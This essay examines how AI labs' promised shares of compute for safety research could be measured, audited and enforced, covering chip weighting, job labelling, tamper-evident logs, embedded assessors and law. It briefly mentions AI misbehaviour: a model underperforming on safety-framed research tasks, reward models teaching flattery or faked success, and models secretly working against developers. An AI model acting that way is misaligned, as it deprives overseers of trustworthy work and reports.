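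### What a private lab lacks

These public bodies use much the same kind of scheduling software as private companies. NERSC's 80 per cent is more secure than a lab's 20 per cent mainly because DOE controls it. According to NERSC's *DOE Office of Science Programs and Allocation Managers*, DOE's managers are responsible for Mission Science time, and NERSC is in charge of only its own reserve and some smaller categories. If NERSC's director wanted more compute for a favourite project, most of the machine's time would still be DOE's to allocate.

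The director of a national laboratory would also gain less from taking outside researchers' time, because the laboratory isn't racing a competitor to release a product and doesn't lose customers when an outside astronomer uses its machine for a week. Laboratories do have their own strategic goals, and DOE Office of Science's *FAQ Detail* says that discretionary time can go towards them. Discretionary time was 10 per cent of the machine at Argonne in 2013, according to ALCF, whereas an AI lab's management can direct all of the company's compute towards its strategic goals.

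Public programmes also settle in advance which work counts. A committee selects each INCITE project before it runs any jobs, so nobody has to argue afterwards about whether its hours qualify, as people did over OpenAI's promised 20 per cent. A lab could do the same without any new law by asking outside experts to award a block of GPU-hours to named safety projects at the start of each year.

Most people who receive computing time on public machines don't work for the organization that allocates it. A university physicist who loses hours can complain to DOE, colleagues or a newspaper without the fears about jobs and shares that led Kahn's OpenAI sources to stay anonymous.

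These measures protect a public programme's share from the cluster's operator, but not from the government that owns the cluster and funds the programme. DOE, for example, could cut INCITE's ceiling to 40 per cent next year. In a private lab, the managers who run the cluster also act for its owner.

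## Whether an outsider could check the share

If a lab's managers gave the safety team a fifth of the chips and never touched the quota again, people outside the company would still have only the managers' word for it. An independent auditor could check the claim in five steps:

1. Fix the denominator, which is the total that the share is a percentage of.
2. Count the compute that each job used.
3. Classify the jobs, to decide which of them were safety work.
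4. Test whether the records are complete.
5. Report the result.

Suppose a lab has 40,000 GPUs in its research cluster, and 8,000 of them run the safety team's jobs all the time. The lab announces that safety gets 20 per cent of its compute.

### The denominator

The lab might also have 20,000 GPUs that serve customers, and cloud companies might run another 10,000 to sell access to its models. The safety team's 8,000 GPUs would then be 20 per cent of the research cluster, 13 per cent of the lab's own chips, or 11 per cent of the total. Epoch AI considers it debatable whether the cloud companies' chips belong in a lab's total, because the lab earns a share of the revenue from them, but a smaller share than from its own service.

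Total compute could also mean either the compute available or the compute used. If the research cluster has 40,000 GPUs, of which 80 per cent are in use on average, and the safety team uses an average of 6,400, the team's share is 20 per cent of the compute used but 16 per cent of the compute available.

The reported share also depends on the period it covers. Anthropic's figure of 6 per cent covers a single week in July. A lab that gave safety work 5 per cent of its compute for twelve weeks of a quarter and 20 per cent in the thirteenth would average just over 6 per cent, but could report 20 per cent by covering only the last week. There is no sign that Anthropic picked an unusual week. Still, an auditor would want figures for the whole quarter, or for a week that the lab didn't choose.

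An auditor can't check the share from public information and would need the company's own records. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if the auditor knew exactly how much compute OpenAI used for safety research, an amount equal to 20 per cent of the low estimate would be only about 13 per cent of the high one.

### Counting chips of different speeds

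Suppose the safety team's 8,000 GPUs are all A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, and the other 32,000 are H100s, the next generation. The team still gets 20 per cent of the GPU-hours. But by Nvidia's specifications, an A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, while the fastest version of the H100 can do 989 trillion. The team's share of peak computing power is therefore

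(8,000 × 312) ÷ (8,000 × 312 + 32,000 × 989) = 7.3 per cent.

If the lab gave the team H100s instead, about 6,900 would provide 20 per cent of the cluster's peak power. The Superalignment team, which reportedly had most of its compute on OpenAI's oldest cluster, may have lost out in the same way.

Peak computing power isn't always the right measure. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time reading the model from memory than calculating, and the A100 lags less in memory speed than in peak computing power. The table shows the safety team's share by four measures.

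| Measure | One A100 | One H100 | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours per hour | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 13% |
| Peak power, all teams using 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 312 | 989 | 7% |
| Peak power, H100 users switching to 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 312 | 1,979 | 4% |

A safety team that mostly tests finished models could fairly say it has about 13 per cent of the lab's useful compute, and one that mostly trains models could say 7 per cent or less. The figure is 4 per cent if the other teams use a faster 8-bit format that the A100 doesn't support. The lab should therefore publish a weight for each type of chip before the quarter begins, so that it can't later choose whichever measure gives the best result.

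The weights have to refer to exact chip models. One version of the H100, made for ordinary servers, reaches only 756 trillion operations a second, and if the lab had bought that version, the safety team's share of peak computing power would be 9 per cent. Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high for neural networks in which half the numbers are zero, and an auditor who used those figures for only one of the two chips would get the ratio between them wrong by a factor of two.

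The auditor would also have to decide when to start counting a job's compute use. Slurm counts idle reserved machines as used, and many jobs in Alibaba's records held chips without ever becoming ready to run. Counting from when a job is ready until it stops would avoid both problems.

### Four hard cases

Nobody would dispute that an experiment to find out whether a model deceives its users is safety research. Other work is harder to classify.

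One hard case is training a model to refuse dangerous requests. This reduces misuse, but a lab would do most of it anyway, because few businesses would buy a model that gives their customers instructions for making weapons. Labs also train models to refuse less when they refuse too often, sometimes in the same training run, and it isn't clear whether that should count as safety work.

Monitoring deployed models catches some serious misuse, but also a lot of ordinary fraud and spam, and the compute it uses could by itself make up much of the share a lab pledged to safety.

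Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has a stronger claim to count as safety work, but engineers can also use its methods to find out why a training run is going badly. Goodfire, an interpretability company, began working inside OpenAI in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI announcement that gives Goodfire's main objective there as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". An auditor could hardly divide the GPU-hours of such a project precisely between safety and product development.

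The last case is work on reward models. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and the second model learns to give answers that score well. A poor reward model may teach the second model to flatter users or fake success on a task. Fixing the reward model makes the second model both safer and a better product.

The next table shows how these choices would change the invented lab's figure. For simplicity, all its chips are now identical. Everything the lab called safety work runs on the 8,000 GPUs in the research cluster, while monitoring runs on the 20,000 GPUs that serve customers. Each row adds one kind of work to the row above.

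| Work counted as safety | GPUs | Share of research cluster (40,000) | Share of all the lab's own chips (60,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on dangerous behaviour and control | 1,600 | 4% | 3% |
| Interpretability | 2,400 | 6% | 4% |
| Training models to refuse | 3,600 | 9% | 6% |
| Reward-model work that also improves the product | 8,000 | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring deployed models | 11,000 | 20%, since monitoring runs elsewhere | 18% |

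The same activity can count as 3 per cent or 20 per cent of compute. A careless lab could even report 27.5 per cent by adding the monitoring to its safety total while still dividing by the research cluster's compute alone.

Partial credit for reward-model work would be a reasonable compromise. If this work counted at half its GPU-hours, the lab's safety share of the research cluster would be 14.5 per cent. The exact fraction matters less than setting it before anyone knows how much credit the lab will need to reach its target.

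Labels are easiest to trust if researchers attach them when they submit a job, with a sentence on its purpose. An auditor could then check a sample of GPU-hours. Sampling jobs would work less well because a few jobs can use nearly all the compute, as they did at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If 30 of 300 GPU-hours picked at random from those labelled as safety belonged to mislabelled jobs, the best estimate would be that a tenth of all the GPU-hours labelled as safety were mislabelled. A reported share of 20 per cent would become about 18 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.7 points either way. That is precise enough for most purposes, provided the auditor and the lab agree on what counts as a mistake.

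### Safety research that only tracks capability

An auditor could look at a job's results instead of judging its purpose. Richard Ren and colleagues did something similar for safety benchmarks in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. For each of dozens of language models, they combined scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single number, then checked how closely scores on safety tests followed that number across the models. Many safety tests followed it closely. For instance, more capable models did better on a well-known test of truthfulness, so a lab could raise its score just by building a bigger model. Other tests showed no such pattern, and on a test of hazardous knowledge the more capable models did worse.

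Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains. The models they tested are now several generations old, but their method could still help an auditor spot a project that only improves scores that would have improved anyway.

It would be too strict as a rule for counting compute, though. A method that makes a model both safer and more useful may be the one every lab adopts, and excluding it would push researchers towards work nobody wants to use. A correlation across finished models also can't show why any one of them improved. Much safety research produces no benchmark score, or produces one long after the quarter has ended. A failed experiment still uses GPU-hours, and a lab shouldn't lose credit for running it.

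Counting compute has the opposite weakness, because it measures effort regardless of results. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, so the amount of compute spent on safety does not measure how much research gets done.

### Safety work that would have happened anyway

A lab can deliver every GPU-hour it promised and still do little more safety work than before. Suppose product teams at the invented lab were already using 2,000 GPUs to test their models for dangerous behaviour. The lab then creates a safety team with 8,000 GPUs, and the product teams stop their own tests because they see that another team now has the job. The audit would correctly find 8,000 GPUs, but the compute used for safety work would have grown by only 6,000 GPUs.

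Economists have studied the same problem in public budgets. Several American states set aside their lottery profits for schools, and critics have long suspected that legislators respond by giving schools less from general taxes. In a 2007 study, William Evans and Ping Zhang compared spending across states and over time. They estimated that each dollar of lottery profit earmarked for schools raised school spending by roughly 50 to 70 cents, with reductions in other school funding offsetting the rest.

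If a lab's compute behaved like the school money, a promised 8,000 GPUs would add between 4,000 and 5,600. Labs may well behave differently, because their compute grows quickly, whereas a legislature has to balance its budget every year and has many programmes competing for the same tax revenue. But a lab's other teams are short of compute, so they have a similar reason to stop giving compute to safety work once it has its own budget.

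An auditor can measure the share for the year before the promise, using the same definition, and track safety work both inside and outside the dedicated team. This can reveal some cases where the promised compute replaces compute that safety work already had. A lab could also promise that the new compute will come on top of existing work, as OpenAI did in 2023. That promise is harder to check than a percentage, because no record shows what the lab would have done otherwise.

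### Finding missing jobs

A dishonest lab could inflate its reported share without inventing any safety research, by leaving some of its other jobs out of the records to shrink the denominator. If the true share is *s* and the lab wants to report *r*, it has to leave out a fraction 1 − *s*/*r* of all its usage. To report 20 per cent, it would have to hide a tenth of its compute if the true share were 18 per cent, and half if it were 10 per cent.

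Hiding that much should be difficult. In a 90-day quarter, 40,000 GPUs provide 86.4 million GPU-hours. The scheduler's records of running jobs, idle time and repairs have to add up to that figure. A missing tenth would be 8.6 million GPU-hours, or 4,000 GPUs running for the whole quarter. The auditor can compare the scheduler's list of machines with three other kinds of record:

- Cloud invoices show how many chips the lab rented and for how long. The cloud company issues them and has no obvious reason to help the lab understate its use.
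- Purchase records and serial numbers do the same for chips the lab owns, and an auditor can visit the building and check a sample.
- Electricity meters show whether chips that the lab describes as idle were really idle. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 4,000 busy GPUs draw about 5 megawatts, and far less if they have nothing to do.

Power use is the roughest of these checks. Some jobs use much less power than others, so a discrepancy of a few per cent proves nothing. The invoices are more exact, but they are awkward to combine if a lab rents from several providers, since each may bill in different units. These checks would probably still reveal a large omission. But a lab that promised 20 per cent and delivered 19 would have to hide only 5 per cent of its total usage to appear compliant, and it could pass that off as time lost to repairs.

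### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

The auditor also needs to know that nobody edited the records before handing them over. A common technique is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different one. If somebody alters an entry from March, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and the chain is broken from there on.

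An administrator who changes a log entry could hide the change by recalculating every later hash in the chain. To make this detectable, the lab sends the latest hash to the auditor every day. The hash reveals nothing useful about the lab's jobs. If someone changes a March entry in June, the new chain won't match the hashes the auditor has held since March.

Checking a long chain from end to end is slow. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree instead, for cases where the organisation keeping the log isn't trusted. They calculated that proving one event was in a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes of data with an ordinary chain, and their prototype did it with 3 kilobytes. With proofs that small, each safety researcher could check that the log still contained their own jobs, and the lab couldn't easily move those jobs to a different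 date or category.

These methods protect a record only after somebody has made it. If a manager labels a product job as safety research on the day it runs, the log will preserve the false label. A job that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain, so the auditor still needs the invoices and the inventory. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central register of the company's research inference workloads, in place since November 2026. The register exists to stop dangerous jobs quickly, but it could also help an auditor find jobs missing from a usage log.

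### Reading jobs from outside

In a less intrusive audit, inspectors would work out what the chips were doing without opening any files. Researchers have made some progress on this. In 2022 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published labelled records from the university's cluster, including each job's use of processors, GPUs and memory over time, and challenged others to identify the type of neural network from those records alone. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that cloud companies could use technical data of this kind to tell large training runs from other work. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check whether a lab had broken a limit on large training runs.

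This could help an outsider check the denominator, total R&D compute, by distinguishing training from serving customers. It would do little to show which compute went to safety work. A lab can use the same program, on the same number of chips for the same length of time, to train a model to write better code or to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Only the training data differ, so someone has to inspect the data to tell which kind of training it was.

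### What assessors at Anthropic may see

Outsiders who might be able to check the share began arriving at AI labs in 2026. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. These evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices and on its equipment.

Anthropic gave this access to six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

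It is less certain whether METR could publish a share of compute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to make public. Evaluators are supposed to see such material and publish their reasoned conclusions. But Anthropic has already published a share of this kind and wants evaluators to monitor it. A percentage also reveals much less to a competitor than a chip count. METR could confirm the 6 per cent without revealing whether the total was 100,000 GPUs or a million.

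METR's first long report from inside Anthropic gives some idea of how an outside check works in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff conducted some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including training compute and headcount. They were studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not how it divided its chips, but an assessor who can see training compute could probably check a safety share without much more access.

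METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the existence of redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

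Missing evidence would do less harm in an audit of compute than in an assessment of how fast AI is accelerating research. That assessment is a matter of judgement, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A share of GPU-hours is mostly arithmetic once everyone has agreed on the definitions. A reader who trusted the auditor would need the percentage, the definition, the chip weights and the error rate in the sample, but not the list of jobs.

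### What assessors at OpenAI may see

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the agreements cover model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. None of them includes how OpenAI divides its compute in its announced scope.

| Assessor | What it will study at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
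| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training runs |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably the quality of its monitors |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour |

OpenAI's conditions are tighter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected tests, and says this isn't comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the staff, may ask for redactions, and bars Transluce from publishing results on models that exist only inside the company. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

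Transluce will, however, publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give the complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If an assessor working under similar terms asked for the safety team's usage records and OpenAI declined, the public would at least learn of the refusal. That would have been useful in 2023, when nobody outside OpenAI knew there was anything to ask about.

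Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work. But according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Almost everything the public knows about the Superalignment team's compute came from employees talking. Under this rule, an assessor who heard the same complaints would have to find usage logs that supported them, or else report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

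Assessors may also hear less than they should. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that employees who are not on an approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Messages could matter a great deal in an audit of compute, because a scheduler's log doesn't show experiments that people never submitted because a manager had already turned down their request for chips.

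OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The terms have already improved. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Those contracts required testers to submit their work for approval before publishing, and they treated anything about OpenAI's business or finances, and the terms of the agreement, as confidential. A tester who learned the safety team's real share under that contract couldn't have published it or explained why not.

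### Adding compute to the scope

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a GovAI paper, recommends that assessors cover at least three subjects: how a lab monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. Compute isn't among them, but the paper suggests that assessors could later check whether labs are keeping promises to slow development. That would require many of the same records as checking a promised share of compute.

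Several of its other recommendations would suit an audit of compute. Assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, which matches how often OpenAI reportedly sets its compute budgets. They would keep editorial control, and the company could redact narrow categories of sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which might persuade more companies to take part by letting them block the findings and disclose only that an assessment took place. Such a clause would make an audit of a promised share nearly useless, because only a lab that had kept its promise would publish the findings, although readers could at least draw their own conclusions when a lab blocked them.

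The assessors would need direct access to infrastructure records. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, they had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. An auditor in that position could check the arithmetic in a lab's report but not whether any jobs were missing from it.

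OpenAI also wants assessors to give companies time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security hole, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. It makes less sense for a compute shortfall, because a lab can't run more safety experiments in a quarter that has ended, and nobody is in danger if the public learns of the shortfall at once. The lab could promise to make up the missing GPU-hours in the next quarter, and the assessor could report on that separately.

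Illinois's SB 315 may eventually require such an audit. Charnock and colleagues note that it makes large developers publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that part of the law. The text they quote doesn't mention shares of compute. But if a lab wrote a promised share into its framework, the auditor might have to check it, and the lab would then have to define safety compute precisely enough for an outsider to measure it.

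## Who can change the settings: management, boards, contracts and law

An auditor can report that a safety team lost its share of compute, but usually only after the quarter has ended. Preventing the loss is harder, because whoever administers a scheduler can change its quotas. In Slurm, an administrator can cut the safety team's limit from 2,000 GPUs to 500 with a one-line command. Slurm's accounting database records such changes and who made them, but the team couldn't reverse the cut, because the administrators answer to the same executives who made the promise.

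### Ways round an untouched quota

Management can reduce the safety team's share of the lab's compute without changing the team's quota, by putting new chips in a separate cluster for product teams. The share can also fall without anyone intending it. If a lab's stock of chips quadruples in a year, a fixed quota will make up only a quarter of its original share.

A lab can also use chips that it doesn't run. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of an outside company that generates training data with AI models and sells it to the lab. The GPU-hours used don't appear in the lab's own records. The paper proposes that labs agree not to buy any AI-generated data.

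Renting cloud chips through intermediaries has a similar effect. An online forum post, *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety regulation*, argues that a disclosure law would easily cover such rentals. It concedes that labs would try to disguise their spending, and relies on severe penalties for executives to deter them. Dean and Larsen are less confident, and list outside compute among the evasions that worry them most, partly because it can happen without deliberate deception. For example, a product team tired of waiting in the internal queue might buy compute elsewhere.

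Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies could evade almost any restriction on AI development by using compute that auditors don't monitor. A scheduler records only what runs on its own clusters.

A lab can also get round the quota by relabelling product work as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition of capability work that should hold up even if companies reframe what they do. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research go uncounted. Dean and Larsen similarly count any compute that improves capabilities as capability compute, even if it also improves safety. In the earlier example of a lab that claimed 20 per cent for safety, this rule would exclude the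 work on reward models from the safety share, which would fall to 9 per cent at most.

Management can also leave a safety team's GPU allocation unchanged but withhold the staff or model access the team needs to use it. A hiring freeze can have the same effect as a smaller quota, because four researchers can't do much with 2,000 GPUs. A team that has to wait three months for access to the newest model will use its GPU-hours to study an older one. A law meant to slow AI development could accidentally restrict safety teams to older models too. One option from the AI Futures Project would let labs use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The AI Futures Project would prefer to exempt safety research, but would drop the exemption if it made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

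### Why a sincere promise can fail

Managers who break a promise may have meant it when they made it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how this happens in a 1977 paper, *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can foresee that once houses stand on the plain, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build there anyway.

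The government in this example has the same goals throughout and learns nothing new, but its best plan changes because the announcement has already had its effect.

A lab's promise can fail in the same way. The earlier release run needs 60 days on 9,000 GPUs, or 67.5 days if the safety team keeps its 2,000. Suppose each day of delay costs the lab $20 million, so keeping the promise costs $150 million. Suppose also that a credible promise is worth $200 million to the lab, because it attracts researchers and reassures regulators, and that breaking it costs $40 million in resignations and bad publicity.

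1. In January the lab promises 2,000 GPUs to its safety team for the year. The promise is worth $200 million and will cost $150 million to keep, so the managers have good reason to make it and they intend to keep it.
2. Researchers join the lab or decide to stay. The lab now has most of the benefit, whatever it does next.
3. In September the release run is ready to start. Keeping the promise would cost $150 million, while breaking it would cost $40 million. The managers break it.
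4. The next January the lab makes the same promise. Researchers remember September and don't believe it, so the lab loses a benefit that it would gladly have paid for.

The lab would therefore be better off if something had stopped it from breaking its promise in September. A penalty of more than $110 million would have done so by making it more expensive to break the promise than to keep it. The lab would never have had to pay the penalty, because it would have kept the promise.

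Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a company benefits from the right to be sued, because otherwise nobody would lend to it or sign a contract with it. A lab that nobody can sue over its safety pledge lacks this advantage.

OpenAI's promise fits the early steps fairly well. Leike called it an effective retention tool, so the company got some of the benefit before it had delivered much compute. The promise fits the third step less well, because if the Superalignment team was short of compute from the start, management may never have planned to deliver the share.

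The model leaves out some reasons a lab might keep its promises. A lab that expects to make many more promises has more reputation at stake than the $40 million assumed here. But circumstances change, and a lab that can't reassign its chips may regret it after a security breach. Kydland and Prescott allowed for emergencies but otherwise wanted rules to be slow and difficult to change. They suggested that new rules on taxes and money might take effect only after two years.

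A much shorter delay would be enough for a lab. If cuts to the safety quota took effect after 90 days, a cut ordered on the day the release run began would come too late to speed it up, because the run takes 67.5 days even without the extra chips. Managers could still change the quota for good reasons, but not to meet the release deadline.

### Who would have to agree

The devices below differ in whose consent the lab needs for an override and what the override costs.

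| Device | Whose consent an override needs | What the override costs | Nearest thing in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary administrative rights | Any executive who can instruct an administrator | Almost nothing | The default in scheduling software |
| Logged two-person rule | A second person, such as the head of safety research | An argument and a permanent record | Two-person authorisation for access to model weights at Anthropic |
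| 90-day notice | Nobody's | A wait that outlasts the release | None announced |
| Budget held by the board | A majority of directors | A formal vote | A board committee at OpenAI that can delay releases |
| Chips owned by a separate body | The owner | The price of chips elsewhere | Public supercomputers |
| Contract with a penalty | The other party, unless the lab chooses to pay | The agreed sum | Labs' non-cancellable deals with suppliers |
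| Statute | The legislature, or a regulator it appoints | Fines or court orders | State laws on published safety frameworks |

No lab has announced that it uses any of the last six for a share of safety compute.

A two-person rule would be the easiest to introduce. The scheduler would accept a lower safety quota only if the head of safety research also approved it, and the log would go to an outside assessor. The rule would stop casual changes, such as a temporary exception that somebody forgets to reverse. It would be weaker against a determined chief executive, who can replace the head of safety. The lab also owns the machines, so its engineers could install another copy of the scheduler without the rule. They would find it hard to do so unnoticed, which is probably the rule's main value.

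A board could control the safety budget and require a vote before anyone reduced it. Directors don't run the product teams and aren't usually working to meet a launch date. But they depend on management for information, and OpenAI's board couldn't enforce even its dismissal of the chief executive in November 2023. Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave it the power to elect a majority of directors. A board elected this way might defend a safety budget more firmly if it controlled one.

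Separate ownership offers stronger protection. If an independent foundation owned 2,000 GPUs and lent them only for safety research, the lab couldn't take them back for a release, just as a national laboratory can't use the computing hours the Department of Energy has awarded to outside scientists. But safety researchers need the lab's newest models. The lab would have to either copy those models onto machines it doesn't control, which creates a risk of theft, or keep them on its own machines, where it could still withhold them.

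A contract could avoid that problem, because the chips and models would stay where they are. But the usual remedy for breach, compensating the other party for its loss, would be far too small. In the example, the safety team loses 1,000 GPUs for 60 days, or 1.44 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $4.3 million, while the lab gains $150 million by finishing early. The chips are worth much more to the lab than their market price because they are linked to the other 8,000 in the cluster.

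The contract would therefore need to specify a larger payment. American courts often refuse to enforce a sum out of proportion to the likely harm, because they regard it as a penalty. They tend to be more lenient if the contract offers a real choice, such as delivering the GPU-hours or paying $200 million to an outside institute. The institute would also have to insist on payment, and one that relied on the lab for grants or access to models might prefer to renegotiate.

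### What existing law could reach

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The law does not require them to reserve any share of compute for safety work, but a lab that wrote such a share into its framework would violate the law if it failed to deliver it.

The penalty under SB 53 would be too small to matter much to a large lab. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a court treated every week of a 13-week quarter as a separate violation, the fines would total at most $13 million, compared with the $150 million in the example. A lab can also amend its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore make it hard for a lab to abandon its promised share secretly, but the lab could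 still do so fairly easily by publishing the change.

SB 53 might help more by protecting employees. It bars developers from preventing staff responsible for managing serious safety risks from reporting violations to the authorities, or punishing them for doing so. A researcher who saw the usage figures could then report a shortfall without having to talk anonymously to a journalist. If the share appeared only in a blog post, a shortfall would not by itself violate the framework, and the researcher would have a weaker claim to protection.

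New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under general laws against deception, the Federal Trade Commission can act against any company for statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A broken promise isn't automatically deceptive, since the company may have meant it at the time. A false claim about the present is easier to challenge, so a lab takes more risk by saying "we dedicate 20 per cent of our compute to safety" than by saying it plans to. The commission would still have to show that the claim mattered to customers' choices. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion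 in 2019 for breaking an order about its privacy promises.

Employees may have a stronger claim if a company recruited them with a promise it never intended to keep. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), California's supreme court let a man sue his employer for fraud over what it had told him about a job for which he had moved from New York to Los Angeles. A safety researcher bringing the same claim would have to prove that executives did not intend to keep the promise when they made it, and internal budget documents from the time could be decisive.

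Investors can also sue over false statements, which is why Dean and Larsen want labs to disclose their compute use in financial filings. They suggest starting with the SB 53 framework and moving to a channel with "real liability" as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully for fear of signing a false statement. That seems right about disclosure, but liability would do less to protect the share itself. Shareholders generally have to show that they lost money, and a lab that secretly moved chips from safety research to a popular product might be worth more.

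Vague statements are legally safer for a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. A court could not easily decide whether 6 per cent of R&D compute is "substantial", and "efforts" include people's time as well as compute.

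### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what they call super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (The Hitavada, 2026), Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies' boards would independently review outside auditors' reports.

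The accord could help with a compute pledge if a lab asked its auditors to check the share, because directors would then receive the result from someone other than management. But the commitments the companies described do not include a minimum share for safety research, and an auditor who found a shortfall would have no power to correct it.

The voluntary Super Intelligence Accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

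In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that legislation cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves, and the overall pace of development. These five principles do not include a minimum share of compute for safety research, but a law based on them would give outsiders much of the access they need to measure a lab's share.

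### Proposals for a required share

In the best-known call for a share of resources, a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A budget includes salaries, so a company could meet the target without giving safety a third of its chips. If Anthropic had applied the target to its R&D compute in 2025, safety would have received about a fifth of all its compute, by Epoch AI's figures, the same percentage OpenAI promised in 2023. The target of a third of R&D compute is more than five times the 6 per cent that Anthropic reported for one week of July 2026.

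ptd takes the figure of 25 per cent from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost at the lower end. The capability threshold at which the commitment would start also involves nuclear power. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion, and from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points. A score of 205 is 36 points higher, or about seven doublings, which would raise the damage to between $440 billion and $880 billion.

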